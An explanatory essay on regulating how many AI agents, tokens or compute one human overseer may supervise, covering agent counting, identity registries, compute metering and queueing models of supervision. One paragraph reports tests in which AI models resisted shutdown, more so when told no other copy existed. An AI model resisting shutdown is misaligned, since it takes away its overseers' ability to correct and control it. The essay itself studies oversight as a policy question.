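*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem of counting agents with a household in 2030. The owner lets Claude fix a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with a GPT model, several small Qwen models and the Alexa system that runs the house. Three months later the FBI arrives because something in this group used a defense contractor's network without permission. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and no one can say which program made the choice. It isn't even clear whether the original Claude and its copies were one agent or eighteen.

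### What counts as one agent

A regulator could count AI models, running copies of a model, sessions (single tasks or conversations with their own memory), or accounts with their own login credentials. It would also have to decide whether to include sub-agents, which are agents that another agent launches to do part of its job.

Suppose the invented insurer uses one model for all its small claims. It starts a new copy for each claim and deletes it when the work is finished, after 19 minutes. It processes all the claims in the same two hours each day, so about 500 copies run at once. These copies share five login accounts, and the insurer has 25 reviewers.

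| What counts as an agent | Number | Agents per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 0.04 |
| Account | 5 | 0.2 |
| Running copy, averaged over the month | 42 | 1.7 |
| Running copy, at the busiest time | 500 | 20 |
| The same, if each copy has three sub-agents | 2,000 | 80 |
| Session | 95,000 a month | 3,800 |

The average in the third row is the number of copies started per hour (132) times the hours each one runs (0.32). The insurer would comply with a legal cap of 20 agents per reviewer under the first four counts but not the last two.

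Counting the copies running at the busiest time seems closest to what people mean by an agent cap, but the insurer could reduce that number by rescheduling. If it spread the claims over 20 hours a day, only 50 copies would run at once, and the cap would require three reviewers instead of 25. The AI would make the same decisions, and some customers would hear back a few hours later.

Averages help against banks that shrink their balance sheets for a reporting date, but they would work badly for counting AI agents. A monthly average of 500 copies allows 360,000 copies to run for a single hour if none run for the rest of the month, and 25 people could not follow what that many copies were doing.

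Arbel and colleagues would count agents by their goals. They imagine twins whom nobody can tell apart. If each twin cares only about herself, the law needs to treat them as two agents, because punishing one won't deter the other. But if both are happy whenever either gets her way, punishing just one achieves nothing, so the law has to treat them as one. Some AI models may resemble the second pair. In tests that Arbel and colleagues cite, models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when researchers told them that no other copy existed.

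Counting all copies with the same goal as one agent makes sense for deciding whom to punish, but it would make a cap on agents per person ineffective, because a firm could run a million copies and report one agent. Inspectors would also have to infer goals from behavior, and two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

### The same theorem with dozens of agents or a thousand

In August 2026, Claude agents at Anthropic wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) compares this run with a later experiment in which a much larger team proved the theorem again. The first run used "dozens" of agents, and the table uses an assumed figure of 50.

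| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 50 | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | 6 billion | 2 billion |
| Output tokens per agent | 120 million | 2 million |

The second run would count as twenty times as much automation as the first under an agent cap, but a third as much under a token limit.

The experiment shows that we can learn little about a job from the number of agents working on it. It doesn't show that large teams are more efficient, because the second team used a newer model and started with 47 results that the first team had already proved. The number of agents also depended on hardware. When the agents shared a single machine, it ran short of memory, disk space or processing power at about 100 agents, and Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its runs of that size. Anthropic reached 1,000 agents by giving each one its own virtual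 machine.

The number of people is also uncertain. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the human contribution to the mathematics in the first run as occasional high-level instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. But Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that a small team started the run and that people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement. With 50 agents, the ratio is 50 per person if only Peng counts and 10 if the team had five members.

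No researcher steered the second run. A lead agent assigned work to the other 999. A firm using this arrangement could say that its employee was responsible only for the lead agent, and that the lead agent was responsible for the rest. So a cap on agents per person would have to count every sub-agent toward the person at the top, however many layers of software are in between.

How many agents a person can supervise depends heavily on the task. A thousand agents per person may be safe when the agents are writing proofs in Lean, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. No program can check in the same way whether an insurer should have paid a claim for a damp ceiling.

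### Team size as a design choice

If a job takes one agent ten hours and divides cleanly into a hundred parts, a hundred agents can do it in six minutes. Developers choose between one agent and many for reasons such as speed and price. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic's Fable 5 model planned the work and handed it to cheaper Sonnet 5 agents. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, this achieved 96 percent of Fable 5's performance at 46 percent of the cost. A firm close to its agent cap could go back to Fable 5 alone. It would pay about twice as much and appear less automated, although AI would still do all the research.

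Sometimes the AI system itself sets the number of agents. Arbel and colleagues note that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, can direct up to 100 sub-agents without being told to. An employee who starts one agent might therefore exceed a cap of 20 without knowing it, unless the software enforces the limit.

Two teams of the same size can also differ greatly in what they can do. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let agents exchange findings through a shared directory while they worked on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems. A team of *k* communicating agents solved as many problems as 4*k* agents working separately, so 20 agents that share their work may solve as many as 80 that don't. But separate agents may do better when computing power is short or progress is hard to measure. Where communication does help, a cap on agents would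 give firms a reason to connect them, which could make it harder for an overseer to trace where a mistake began.

### Agents per employee

Companies' figures for agents per employee have the same problems. Anthropic's study of its own workforce did use a definite unit, finding that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. For an employee who works 40 hours a week, that is 240 agent-hours a week, which could mean six agents running throughout the working day or an average of 1.4 running day and night all week.

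Agents per person are also harder to count when people share agents. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a change from one person working with one agent to groups of people and agents sharing a workspace. If the insurer's 25 reviewers all use the same 500 agents, each reviewer could be responsible for 20 of them or for all 500.

The law could require one named person for each agent. That would make counting simple, but the named person might be a junior employee who has no power to stop the agent or has never looked at its work.

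### Identifying the agents

To enforce an agent cap, an inspector has to connect each agent to a person. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity, as opposed to "thick" identity, which distinguishes the agents from one another. Thin identity is already hard to establish, because people who might be liable for their agents' actions would prefer not to be traced. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a human identity.

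Some of the technology needed to count agents per responsible person exists. The Agent2Agent Protocol is a standard for communication between agents, and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lets companies manage their agents' identities. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that current tools of this kind can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

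Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that would tie every AI system to at least one identified legal person. To support a cap on agents, the registry would have to go further, because a company is also a legal person and could register a million agents in its own name. It would also need a narrower definition of an agent. They count both a copy that an agent makes of itself and a system of several agents acting together. This broad definition helps ensure that someone is responsible, but the team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem could then count as 1,000 agents, as one, or as 1,001 if the team is counted along with its members.

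Arbel and colleagues suggest a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and people would own. Owners would have to disclose who they are, and an action would legally count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. An inspector could then trace any valid action to the owners without working out which copy of the AI performed it. However, one A-corp could contain any number of agents, so the proposal would help more with assigning liability than with enforcing a cap on agents per person.

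European law doesn't provide a ready-made unit for counting agents. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write that most agents are "AI systems" under the EU's AI Act, but they argue that the Act tacitly assumes regulators can draw a boundary around a system when a company deploys it. An agent that later starts sub-agents or connects to other companies' agents doesn't stay within that boundary.

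Agents may be easiest to count at a point they all have to pass through. In Anthropic's second Fermat run, each agent worked in a closed environment, and its only outside connection was to a gateway that relayed requests to the model and the shared files. A gateway like this could record when each agent started and stopped and, if the limit were twenty, refuse to connect a twenty-first. It wouldn't detect agents that a firm ran elsewhere on its own computers. It would also miss agents that employees use without permission, which Blycha and colleagues believe are present in most organizations.

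### Counting each person once

A cap of 20 agents per person also fails if one person can register as ten. Within a firm, an inspector can check for this by comparing the register with the payroll. Checking is harder with the general public, since someone could open accounts with ten AI suppliers and run 20 agents on each.

One possible solution is a personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real person. It doesn't have to reveal who the holder is. The issuer checks each applicant and gives them only one credential. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises.

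Privacy protections make these credentials harder to use for a cap. In typical designs, the holder has a different pseudonym at each service, so that companies can't track the holder by comparing records. Each supplier could enforce its own limit of 20 agents per person, but none could tell that the same person had 200 in total. To enforce a single limit, suppliers would need a common pseudonym for each person or a central register, and either would reduce privacy. People could also sell or lend their credentials, and a valid credential doesn't show that its holder is supervising any agents.

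### Limits on output per person

Some institutions limit how much each person may submit, which avoids having to define an agent. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has accepted at most six applications per principal investigator in a calendar year, under a limit announced that July. The NIH said that some investigators had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, and that rapid submission on this scale, which AI makes easier, could strain its review process. It also said that few investigators averaged more than six applications a year, so the limit affects only a small number of them.

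STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, allows at most five submissions per author for its June 2027 meeting, and every listed author must be human. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the limit to the volume of submissions. AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems, even for authors who don't understand them, and the program committee can't properly discuss too many submissions. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules.

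STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions. The committee's document gives about 800 for the two previous conferences, presumably meaning 800 each, so submissions have roughly doubled. They might have risen further without the limit. At ICLR, a large machine learning conference, submissions tripled in a year to 60,000.

A limit per person restricts total volume only through the number of people:

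maximum number of papers = limit per author × number of authors ÷ average number of authors per paper.

If everyone wrote alone, 333 people could submit 1,665 papers without breaking STOC's rule. With three authors on each paper, it would take at least 999 people.

The limit also affects only those who would otherwise exceed it. Suppose 1,000 researchers write alone. Ten of them submit 20 papers each and the other 990 submit one each, or 1,190 in total. A limit of five papers per researcher reduces the total to 1,040. If AI then helps the 990 write two papers each, the total rises to 2,030, and everyone is still within the limit.

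STOC's committee has 99 members, so 1,665 submissions is almost 17 per member, compared with about eight if there had been 800. The number of submissions per member is closer to the committee's concern than the number of papers per author, but the rule doesn't control that ratio.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* also require an author to record a talk of about 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work, so every paper takes up some of an author's time. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but not to give the talk. Unlike a limit of five papers, the talks test whether a person understands the work. Reviewers don't have to watch them, though they may reject a paper solely because its talk is poor. At 25 minutes each, a committee member could watch 17 talks in about seven hours.

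The insurer could also have an output limit, such as its present average of 3,800 small claims per reviewer per month. Unlike an agent cap, this limit would still require all 25 reviewers if a software update doubled the agents' speed. The insurer couldn't cut its staff by rescheduling the claims or merging agents either.

Neither type of limit stops total automation from growing if firms can hire more people. A cap of 20 agents per person would allow two billion agents in a country with 100 million workers. At the insurer, 20 more agents would cost $400 a month and require another reviewer, who would cost $6,000 a month. The cap would therefore raise the cost of each additional agent from $20 to $320 a month, and the insurer would keep adding agents as long as each one earned more than that.

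## Limiting computing power and tokens per overseer

A compute cap avoids some of the trouble of counting agents. If the insurer reschedules its claims so that fewer agents run at once, the AI still uses about as much computing power. Computing power also comes from physical chips that take up space and draw electricity, and suppliers already meter it to bill customers. *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, argues that limiting what complex software can do worldwide looks almost impossible, but that computing power is much easier to control.

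### Reading speed as a benchmark

One way to choose a figure for the cap is to ask how much an overseer could read. People read around 250 words a minute, according to *Why we need more compute for inference*, which is about 330 tokens. Someone who did nothing else for 150 hours a month would read

330 × 60 × 150 ≈ 3 million tokens.

A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces as much in a little over eight hours as one full-time reader can read in a month. If the model wrote day and night, reading all its output would take 87 full-time readers.

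To convert tokens into computing operations, engineers use a rule of thumb of about 2 operations per active parameter per token. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and these are the active ones. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a month's reading takes

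2 × 100 billion × 3 million = 6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could do this in ten minutes at full speed, but chips usually run well below full speed when generating text.

At the invented insurer, 3 million tokens per reviewer would allow about 790 tokens, or 590 words, for each of the reviewer's 3,800 small claims. That is enough for the AI to explain each decision briefly. But a reviewer who read every explanation would have no time to check any of them against the file or to decide 200 large claims.

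A cap at reading speed would also be very strict for work that people don't need to read in full. Google said in 2026 that it processes 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, according to mithils3 in *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*. Reading them all would take more than a billion people working full time, but presumably few of those tokens need an overseer's attention.

### Which tokens to count

At each step an agent takes, the model uses the whole conversation so far as input, including any files the agent has opened. Suppliers store intermediate results in a cache to avoid processing all of this again. They charge roughly a tenth as much for cached tokens as for new input, according to *Agentic-imodels* (2026).

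*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analyzes ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code. The table compares the engineer's token use with the 3 million tokens a person could read in a month.

| What the cap counts | Tokens in ten weeks | Months of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 3.6 million | 1.2 |
| Output and new input | 52 million | 17 |
| All tokens, with cached ones counted as a tenth | 146 million | 49 |
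| All tokens | 993 million | 331 |

Under a cap of 3 million tokens a month, applied over ten weeks (about 2.3 months), the engineer would have used about half the allowance if only output tokens counted, and 144 times the allowance if all tokens counted.

Other agents show a similar pattern. In the tests that *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) describes, 99.1 percent of the tokens were input, most of it cached.

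Measuring operations instead of tokens doesn't remove the problem. The model skips most of the calculation for cached tokens, but still has to read them for every new token it writes. A typical request in the engineer's log had 804 new input tokens, 389 output tokens and 153,355 cached tokens. The rule of thumb gives 130 times as many operations for this request with the cached tokens counted as without them, and the true figure is somewhere in between. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that the request used 11.5 watt-hours. Their model gives 0.66 watt-hours if cached tokens use no energy and 30.1 if they use as much as new ones. They had no meter readings to check these figures against.

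### Tokens per decision

Even with a clear rule about caching, tokens are a poor proxy for decisions. In the engineer's log, the average number of cached tokens per response rose from 70,000 in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last, while output per response stayed about the same. An agent could therefore use five times as many tokens to settle a claim at the end of a long session as to settle an identical claim at the start. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting every task in a new session would have cut the energy used by about 60 percent. The insurer could comply with a cap on all tokens by starting new sessions in the same way, without its AI deciding any fewer claims.

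Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose the insurer's AI uses 200 tokens to approve a claim outright, but 5,000 if it works through the policy first. A token cap would allow 25 times as many quick approvals as careful decisions. This would encourage the insurer to shorten the reasoning, which is often what a reviewer would most want to read.

The best evidence on how token use varies is *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight AI models four times each on the same 500 software problems. A model's most expensive run on a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest, and the gap could be as large as thirtyfold. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and Kimi-K2 was the least accurate of the eight.

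Token use was also only weakly related to how hard a problem was for people. Experts had estimated how long each problem would take a professional developer. About 7 percent of the problems estimated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem estimated at over an hour, and 11 percent of the over-an-hour problems used fewer tokens than the average under-15-minute one.

A token limit for each task could still help stop agents that are stuck. Bai and colleagues found that expensive runs often involved opening and editing the same files repeatedly, and that accuracy stopped improving beyond a moderate number of tokens. A hard monthly cap is riskier because models underestimate how many tokens they will need, so an agent could hit the cap halfway through a job. A half-finished update to the insurer's payment system, for example, may be worse than no update at all.

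A cap on operations has a different weakness. It lets smaller models process more tokens, because they need fewer operations per token. With 10 billion active parameters instead of 100 billion, the allowance of 6 × 10¹⁷ operations covers 30 million tokens, ten times what the overseer could read. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the AI chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. Firms short of computing power would have a reason to switch to weaker models, which may need more supervision.

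### Inflated token use at Meta and Amazon

Employers have already found that staff can easily change their token counts. According to Fortune (2026), a Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which ranked the company's top 250 token users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Meta's more than 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. That is about 700 million each, or more than 230 times what a person could read in a month. Some employees left agents running for hours just to increase their totals.

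Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon staff ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar leaderboard. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, describes developers at Microsoft and Salesforce doing much the same to meet targets for AI use.

A cap would reward low token counts, so firms would be more likely to hide their token use than to waste tokens. Before a cap begins, though, waste could benefit them. If a regulator set each firm's allowance at 90 percent of its use in the previous year, a firm that had run agents on pointless tasks would receive a larger allowance.

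### How a fixed cap loosens

A cap that is strict today may soon have little effect, because AI needs less and less computing power to do the same work. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In one example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

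This figure measures prices, which also fall when chips get cheaper or suppliers accept lower profits, and neither of these changes the number of operations a task needs. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes. They found a slower overall fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed about 3-fold to better algorithms. Only the improvement in algorithms allows more work under a cap stated in operations.

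Suppose the insurer's cap now allows exactly 3,800 small claims per reviewer per month, and these trends apply to its claims.

| Cap stated in | Yearly gain | Claims allowed after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 13-fold | 49,400 | 642,200 | 8.3 million |
| Operations | 3-fold | 11,400 | 34,200 | 102,600 |

The insurer has 95,000 small claims a month. The dollar cap would require only two reviewers after a year, and the cap on operations would require only one after three years.

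But routine claims may not follow these trends. Gundlach and colleagues found that on the same science test, the price of the highest level of performance fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. If prices fell 1.7-fold a year, a dollar cap would allow about 18,700 claims per reviewer after three years, and the insurer would still need six reviewers.

A dollar cap could even become stricter over time for firms that always use the best model. The cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) similarly finds that the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models raised token use faster than the price per token fell. A fixed token cap would therefore allow these firms fewer tasks, although the AI might do each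 one better.

A cap on the rated computing power of a firm's chips can also loosen as newer hardware arrives. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' total computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Most of the 4.6-fold rise came from more computing power, which a fixed cap per overseer would restrict. But each unit of rated computing power could also run about 1.8 times as many agents as before (4.6 ÷ 2.6), and the cap would not restrict that gain.

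A regulator could lower the cap each year to offset these gains, but would first have to measure them. Zhu compared methods for 2025 and 2026. Tracking the price of each model over time, as statistical agencies do for software, shows prices falling about 10 percent a year. Adjusting for the quality of the models on sale raises that to about 52 percent. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data also changes the result substantially, though it barely changes which models rank highest. Firms would have good reason to argue for whichever method lowered the cap least.

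Rapid growth in demand could make a cap bind anyway. The value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). At that rate, a cap set at ten times current use would bind in less than four months.

### Proposals to limit inference

Lawmakers have so far focused more on the computing power used in training. A US executive order from 2023, since rescinded, required registration of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training is easier to regulate than inference because it is largely finished before release, while inference continues for as long as people use the model.

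Training compute thresholds are a less reliable guide to capability now that models can reason for longer when used. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that on certain tests, a model without this kind of reasoning would need ten times as much training compute to match one that has it. But extra inference has diminishing returns, so developers can't substitute it for training indefinitely.

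*Keep the Future Human* proposes hard limits on the computing power used for AI training and inference. Its appendixes give example limits of 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for inference. An international agency could lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if developers showed that this was safe.

The inference limit applies to each AI system, however many people oversee it. A system running at the limit for a month would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. If each overseer's allowance were 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, enough to produce a month's reading, the system would need about 430 million overseers. The two limits differ so much because the essay's limit is meant to prevent runaway superintelligence, while a cap per overseer is meant to keep an ordinary workload within what people can follow.

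The essay's method of counting would still be useful for a cap per overseer. It includes all the computation that could have affected an output, such as the work of other AI models that supplied the input, so the insurer couldn't reduce its total by having one model read the files and another write the decisions. The count goes back only to the last point where a person significantly changed the input. This limit is sensible, but it would tempt firms to have someone make a quick edit partway through and call it significant.

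### Cloud records and chip meters

For a firm that rents its AI, the supplier's billing records are the obvious evidence, since the supplier has to count tokens to charge for them. The firm's own logs are much less reliable. In the engineer's log, the input field left out every token that passed through the cache, so an inspector who added the input and output fields would have counted only 0.38 percent of the total. The main log also recorded only the last step of each sub-agent's work, which understated sub-agents' token use tenfold.

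A bill is incomplete too, because it shows which account used the tokens but not who was supervising. The firm would have to give each overseer a separate account or keep its own record. As with a cap on agents, an inspector would also need records from every supplier the firm uses.

A firm that runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers may have no bill to inspect. The inspector would then have to rely on information from the chips. *Keep the Future Human* proposes that whoever holds the hardware should report the total computation performed on it. Connected clusters capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second would also need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data from the chips and requests for more computation.

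That threshold would be far too high to enforce a cap per overseer. The insurer's 25 reviewers have a combined allowance of 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a month, which a cluster at the threshold could perform in 15 seconds. A single chip rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about four hours, or just under two days if it ran at a tenth of its rated speed. The regulator would have to meter individual chips in ordinary offices, where one extra chip could multiply the insurer's capacity without anyone noticing.

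Counting the chips wouldn't be enough either, because their output depends on how engineers set them up. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of an Nvidia design that splits inference between two groups of chips, one for the part that needs the most memory and the other for the part that needs the most calculation. The split gets considerably more work out of the hardware without changing its rated speed.

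Electricity use is harder to hide than chips, but an inspector would struggle to work out token use from a power bill because estimates of the electricity needed for the same work vary widely. For the engineer's ten weeks of work, Vartziotis and colleagues' method gives about 250 kilowatt-hours, while EcoLogits, an existing tool that ignores input tokens, gives about 10.

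## How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers base their estimates of how many machines one person can supervise on how long a machine can work alone and how long a person then needs to help it, rather than on reading speed.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can keep working effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot performs acceptably after a person stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get the robot going again. One robot takes up this fraction of the person's time:

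attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time).

Fan-out is 1 divided by the attention demand, so

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Suppose a delivery robot drives by itself for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. It takes up a tenth of an operator's time, so its fan-out is 10.

The other common formula, from Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, divides a robot's activity time by its interaction time. If the delivery robot keeps moving while the operator helps it, its activity time is ten minutes and the result is again 10. If it stands still, its activity time is nine minutes and the result is 9. The operator then has ten robots, nine of which are moving at any moment.

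A higher fan-out doesn't always mean a person gets more done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that engineers can lengthen neglect time by slowing a robot down. At half speed, the delivery robot might drive for 18 minutes between requests, which raises its fan-out to 19. But 18 robots moving at half speed cover the same distance as nine at full speed. A cap of ten robots per operator would rule out the slower fleet, even though that fleet delivers as much as the faster one and keeps the operator equally busy.

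Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. The operator has to choose which robot to help, work out what has happened to it, plan a solution and give instructions. The first two steps take longer when there are more robots. If each additional robot added three seconds to every interaction, the operator could manage seven delivery robots instead of ten. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that the effort of understanding each robot's situation is the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are.

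For AI agents, the hardest part may be deciding when neglect time ends, because an agent's performance can look fine until someone checks the results. A delivery robot that hits a tree stops moving, but an agent that misreads an insurance policy can go on settling claims at full speed.

### Waiting for help

The basic formula assumes that help arrives as soon as a machine needs it. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, add two delays. A machine may have to queue while the operator deals with another one, or it may wait because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. With these delays,

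fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + time in the queue + time unnoticed) + 1.

If each delivery robot waits an average of 20 seconds in the queue and 100 seconds unnoticed, its fan-out falls from 10 to 4.

Mitchell and colleagues measured these delays in an experiment with 12 people, each supervising four simulated military drones on a mission to destroy air defenses. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and one with 13. Unnoticed problems caused 63 percent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one, while queues caused only 5 and 11 percent. The rest of the waiting happened while the operator worked on the drone's problem. People whose drones waited longer unnoticed had much lower mission scores, with a correlation of −0.89.

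Some operators became overloaded in the harder session. One left a drone circling for more than seven minutes, so it missed its last three targets, while two of the others kept to their plans. Another operator tried to keep up with all four drones and did badly with all of them.

The most automated version of the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator canceled the action within 30 seconds. Its users had the least waiting time, but they destroyed more off-limits targets than users of two of the three other versions. That difference may be due to chance, because only three people used each version and there were eight such mistakes in all.

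Mitchell and colleagues conclude that a person can supervise only a limited number of vehicles, however autonomous the vehicles are. They couldn't determine that number from their experiment because every participant supervised four drones.

### Estimates for drones, cars and AI agents

Other experiments give very different numbers, partly because they ask people to do different things. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared nine earlier studies, all using simulations. In one of them, a person could handle only one drone while navigating it and operating its equipment, but two with an autopilot. People could handle four or five when software did some of the navigation and proposed actions for them to approve, and eight to twelve when the vehicles largely navigated themselves. The highest figure was for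 Tomahawk missiles, which fly fast and don't come back, so a person has little time to do more than change their targets.

These figures don't share a standard of success, since most of the studies had expert observers judge whether performance was acceptable. Cummings and colleagues also describe a model that penalized missed targets and delays. In that model, one person did best with two to four combat drones, and performance fell considerably beyond about five.

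In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated self-driving vehicles and passed any that needed help to a separate operator. They monitored best with five to seven vehicles and could cope with brief surges to nine. With only three, they often handed over vehicles that needed no help. A very low cap on vehicles per person could therefore make supervision worse.

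There is less evidence about AI agents. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tests a tool for people who run several coding agents at once. Participants felt comfortable supervising an average of 4.19 out of six agents without the tool and 5.69 with it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tests a new interface for checking what agents have done. The interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve the accuracy of their judgments. A regulator who set an agent cap by asking overseers how many agents they could handle might set it too high, because overseers can feel comfortable while still missing mistakes.

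Machines may also take some of the operator's attention during neglect time, which the formula treats as free. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), people described dividing their attention while an agent ran, because it might finish, stall or need something from them at any moment. If the operator of the delivery robots spent six seconds of every unattended minute glancing at each robot, fan-out would drop from 10 to about 5.

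The amount of supervision an agent needs depends on its task. The 17 software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave their agents fairly small tasks, so they could leave an agent alone and check the result afterwards. Checking only at the end is riskier when a task runs for days, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

### Overseers as a queue

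Fan-out describes averages, but requests for help come irregularly. Mitchell and colleagues compare the operator to a queue with one server, like a shop with a single checkout. If *N* machines each make *r* requests an hour, each request takes *s* hours, and there are *c* overseers, then

utilization = *N* × *r* × *s* ÷ *c*.

Utilization is the fraction of an overseer's time spent handling requests for help. Suppose each machine sends one request an hour and each request takes three minutes, or 0.05 hours. An overseer with 18 machines has a utilization of 18 × 1 × 0.05, or 90 percent. With 20 machines it reaches 100 percent, which leaves no time to catch up after a busy spell.

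If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average wait for a single overseer is

wait = *s* × utilization ÷ (1 − utilization).

This version of the formula assumes that machines keep sending requests while earlier ones wait, as an AI agent with many cases could. It also assumes that handling times vary widely, with many short requests and a few long ones. The last column of the table uses the equivalent formula for a group of overseers, which the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out for telephone exchanges.

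| Machines per overseer | Utilization | Average wait with one overseer | Average wait with a pool of 50 overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes | Under 1 second |
| 14 | 70% | 7 minutes | Under 1 second |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes | 45 seconds |
| 20 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Going from 18 machines to 19 adds about 6 percent to a single overseer's work but more than doubles the wait. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research recommending that operators spend no more than 70 percent of their time on interactions. In this example, that limits the overseer to 14 machines, 30 percent fewer than the basic fan-out of 20.

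### Why a pool copes better

When 50 people each supervise 18 machines separately, the machines wait about 120 times as long as when the same 50 people share all 900, even though the overseer ratio is the same. Working separately, one person may have four requests waiting while a colleague has nothing to do. In the pool, a request waits only if all 50 people are busy.

Random variation also matters less in a large group. At 90 percent utilization, the pool's requests need 45 people on average, and the number needed typically varies by about √45, or 7, which is 15 percent of the average. For one overseer, the average is 0.9 and the typical variation is about √0.9, or 0.95, which is more than the average.

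A cap of 18 machines per overseer would therefore be loose for a one-person firm and strict for a large one. A limit on waiting time would account for this difference. If the law allowed an average wait of three minutes, a lone overseer could supervise ten machines, while the pool could supervise at least 19 per person.

The table leaves out the extra time that pooled overseers may need for each request. Someone who always supervises the same 18 machines knows what those machines are doing, but a member of the pool may have to find out each time. If this lengthened the average request from 3 minutes to 3.6, utilization would rise from 90 to 108 percent and the pool's queue would grow without limit. The 50 separate overseers would then do better, even with waits of 27 minutes.

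### When all the machines need help at once

The table also assumes that machines run into trouble independently. Machines that run the same software or share the same streets often run into trouble at the same time, as robotaxis did during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025.

Suppose all 900 machines meet the same problem and ask for help at once. If no other requests arrive, 50 overseers can clear these in 54 minutes. But if the usual 900 requests an hour keep arriving, the overseers have time for only 100 more an hour, so clearing the backlog takes nine hours. Pooling the overseers doesn't shorten this, because if they worked separately, each would have 18 extra requests and time for two of them an hour, which also takes nine hours.

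An inspector looking at monthly figures would hardly notice the 900 extra requests. If the machines run day and night, those requests are about 0.14 percent of a month's total and would raise average utilization from 90 percent to 90.1 percent.

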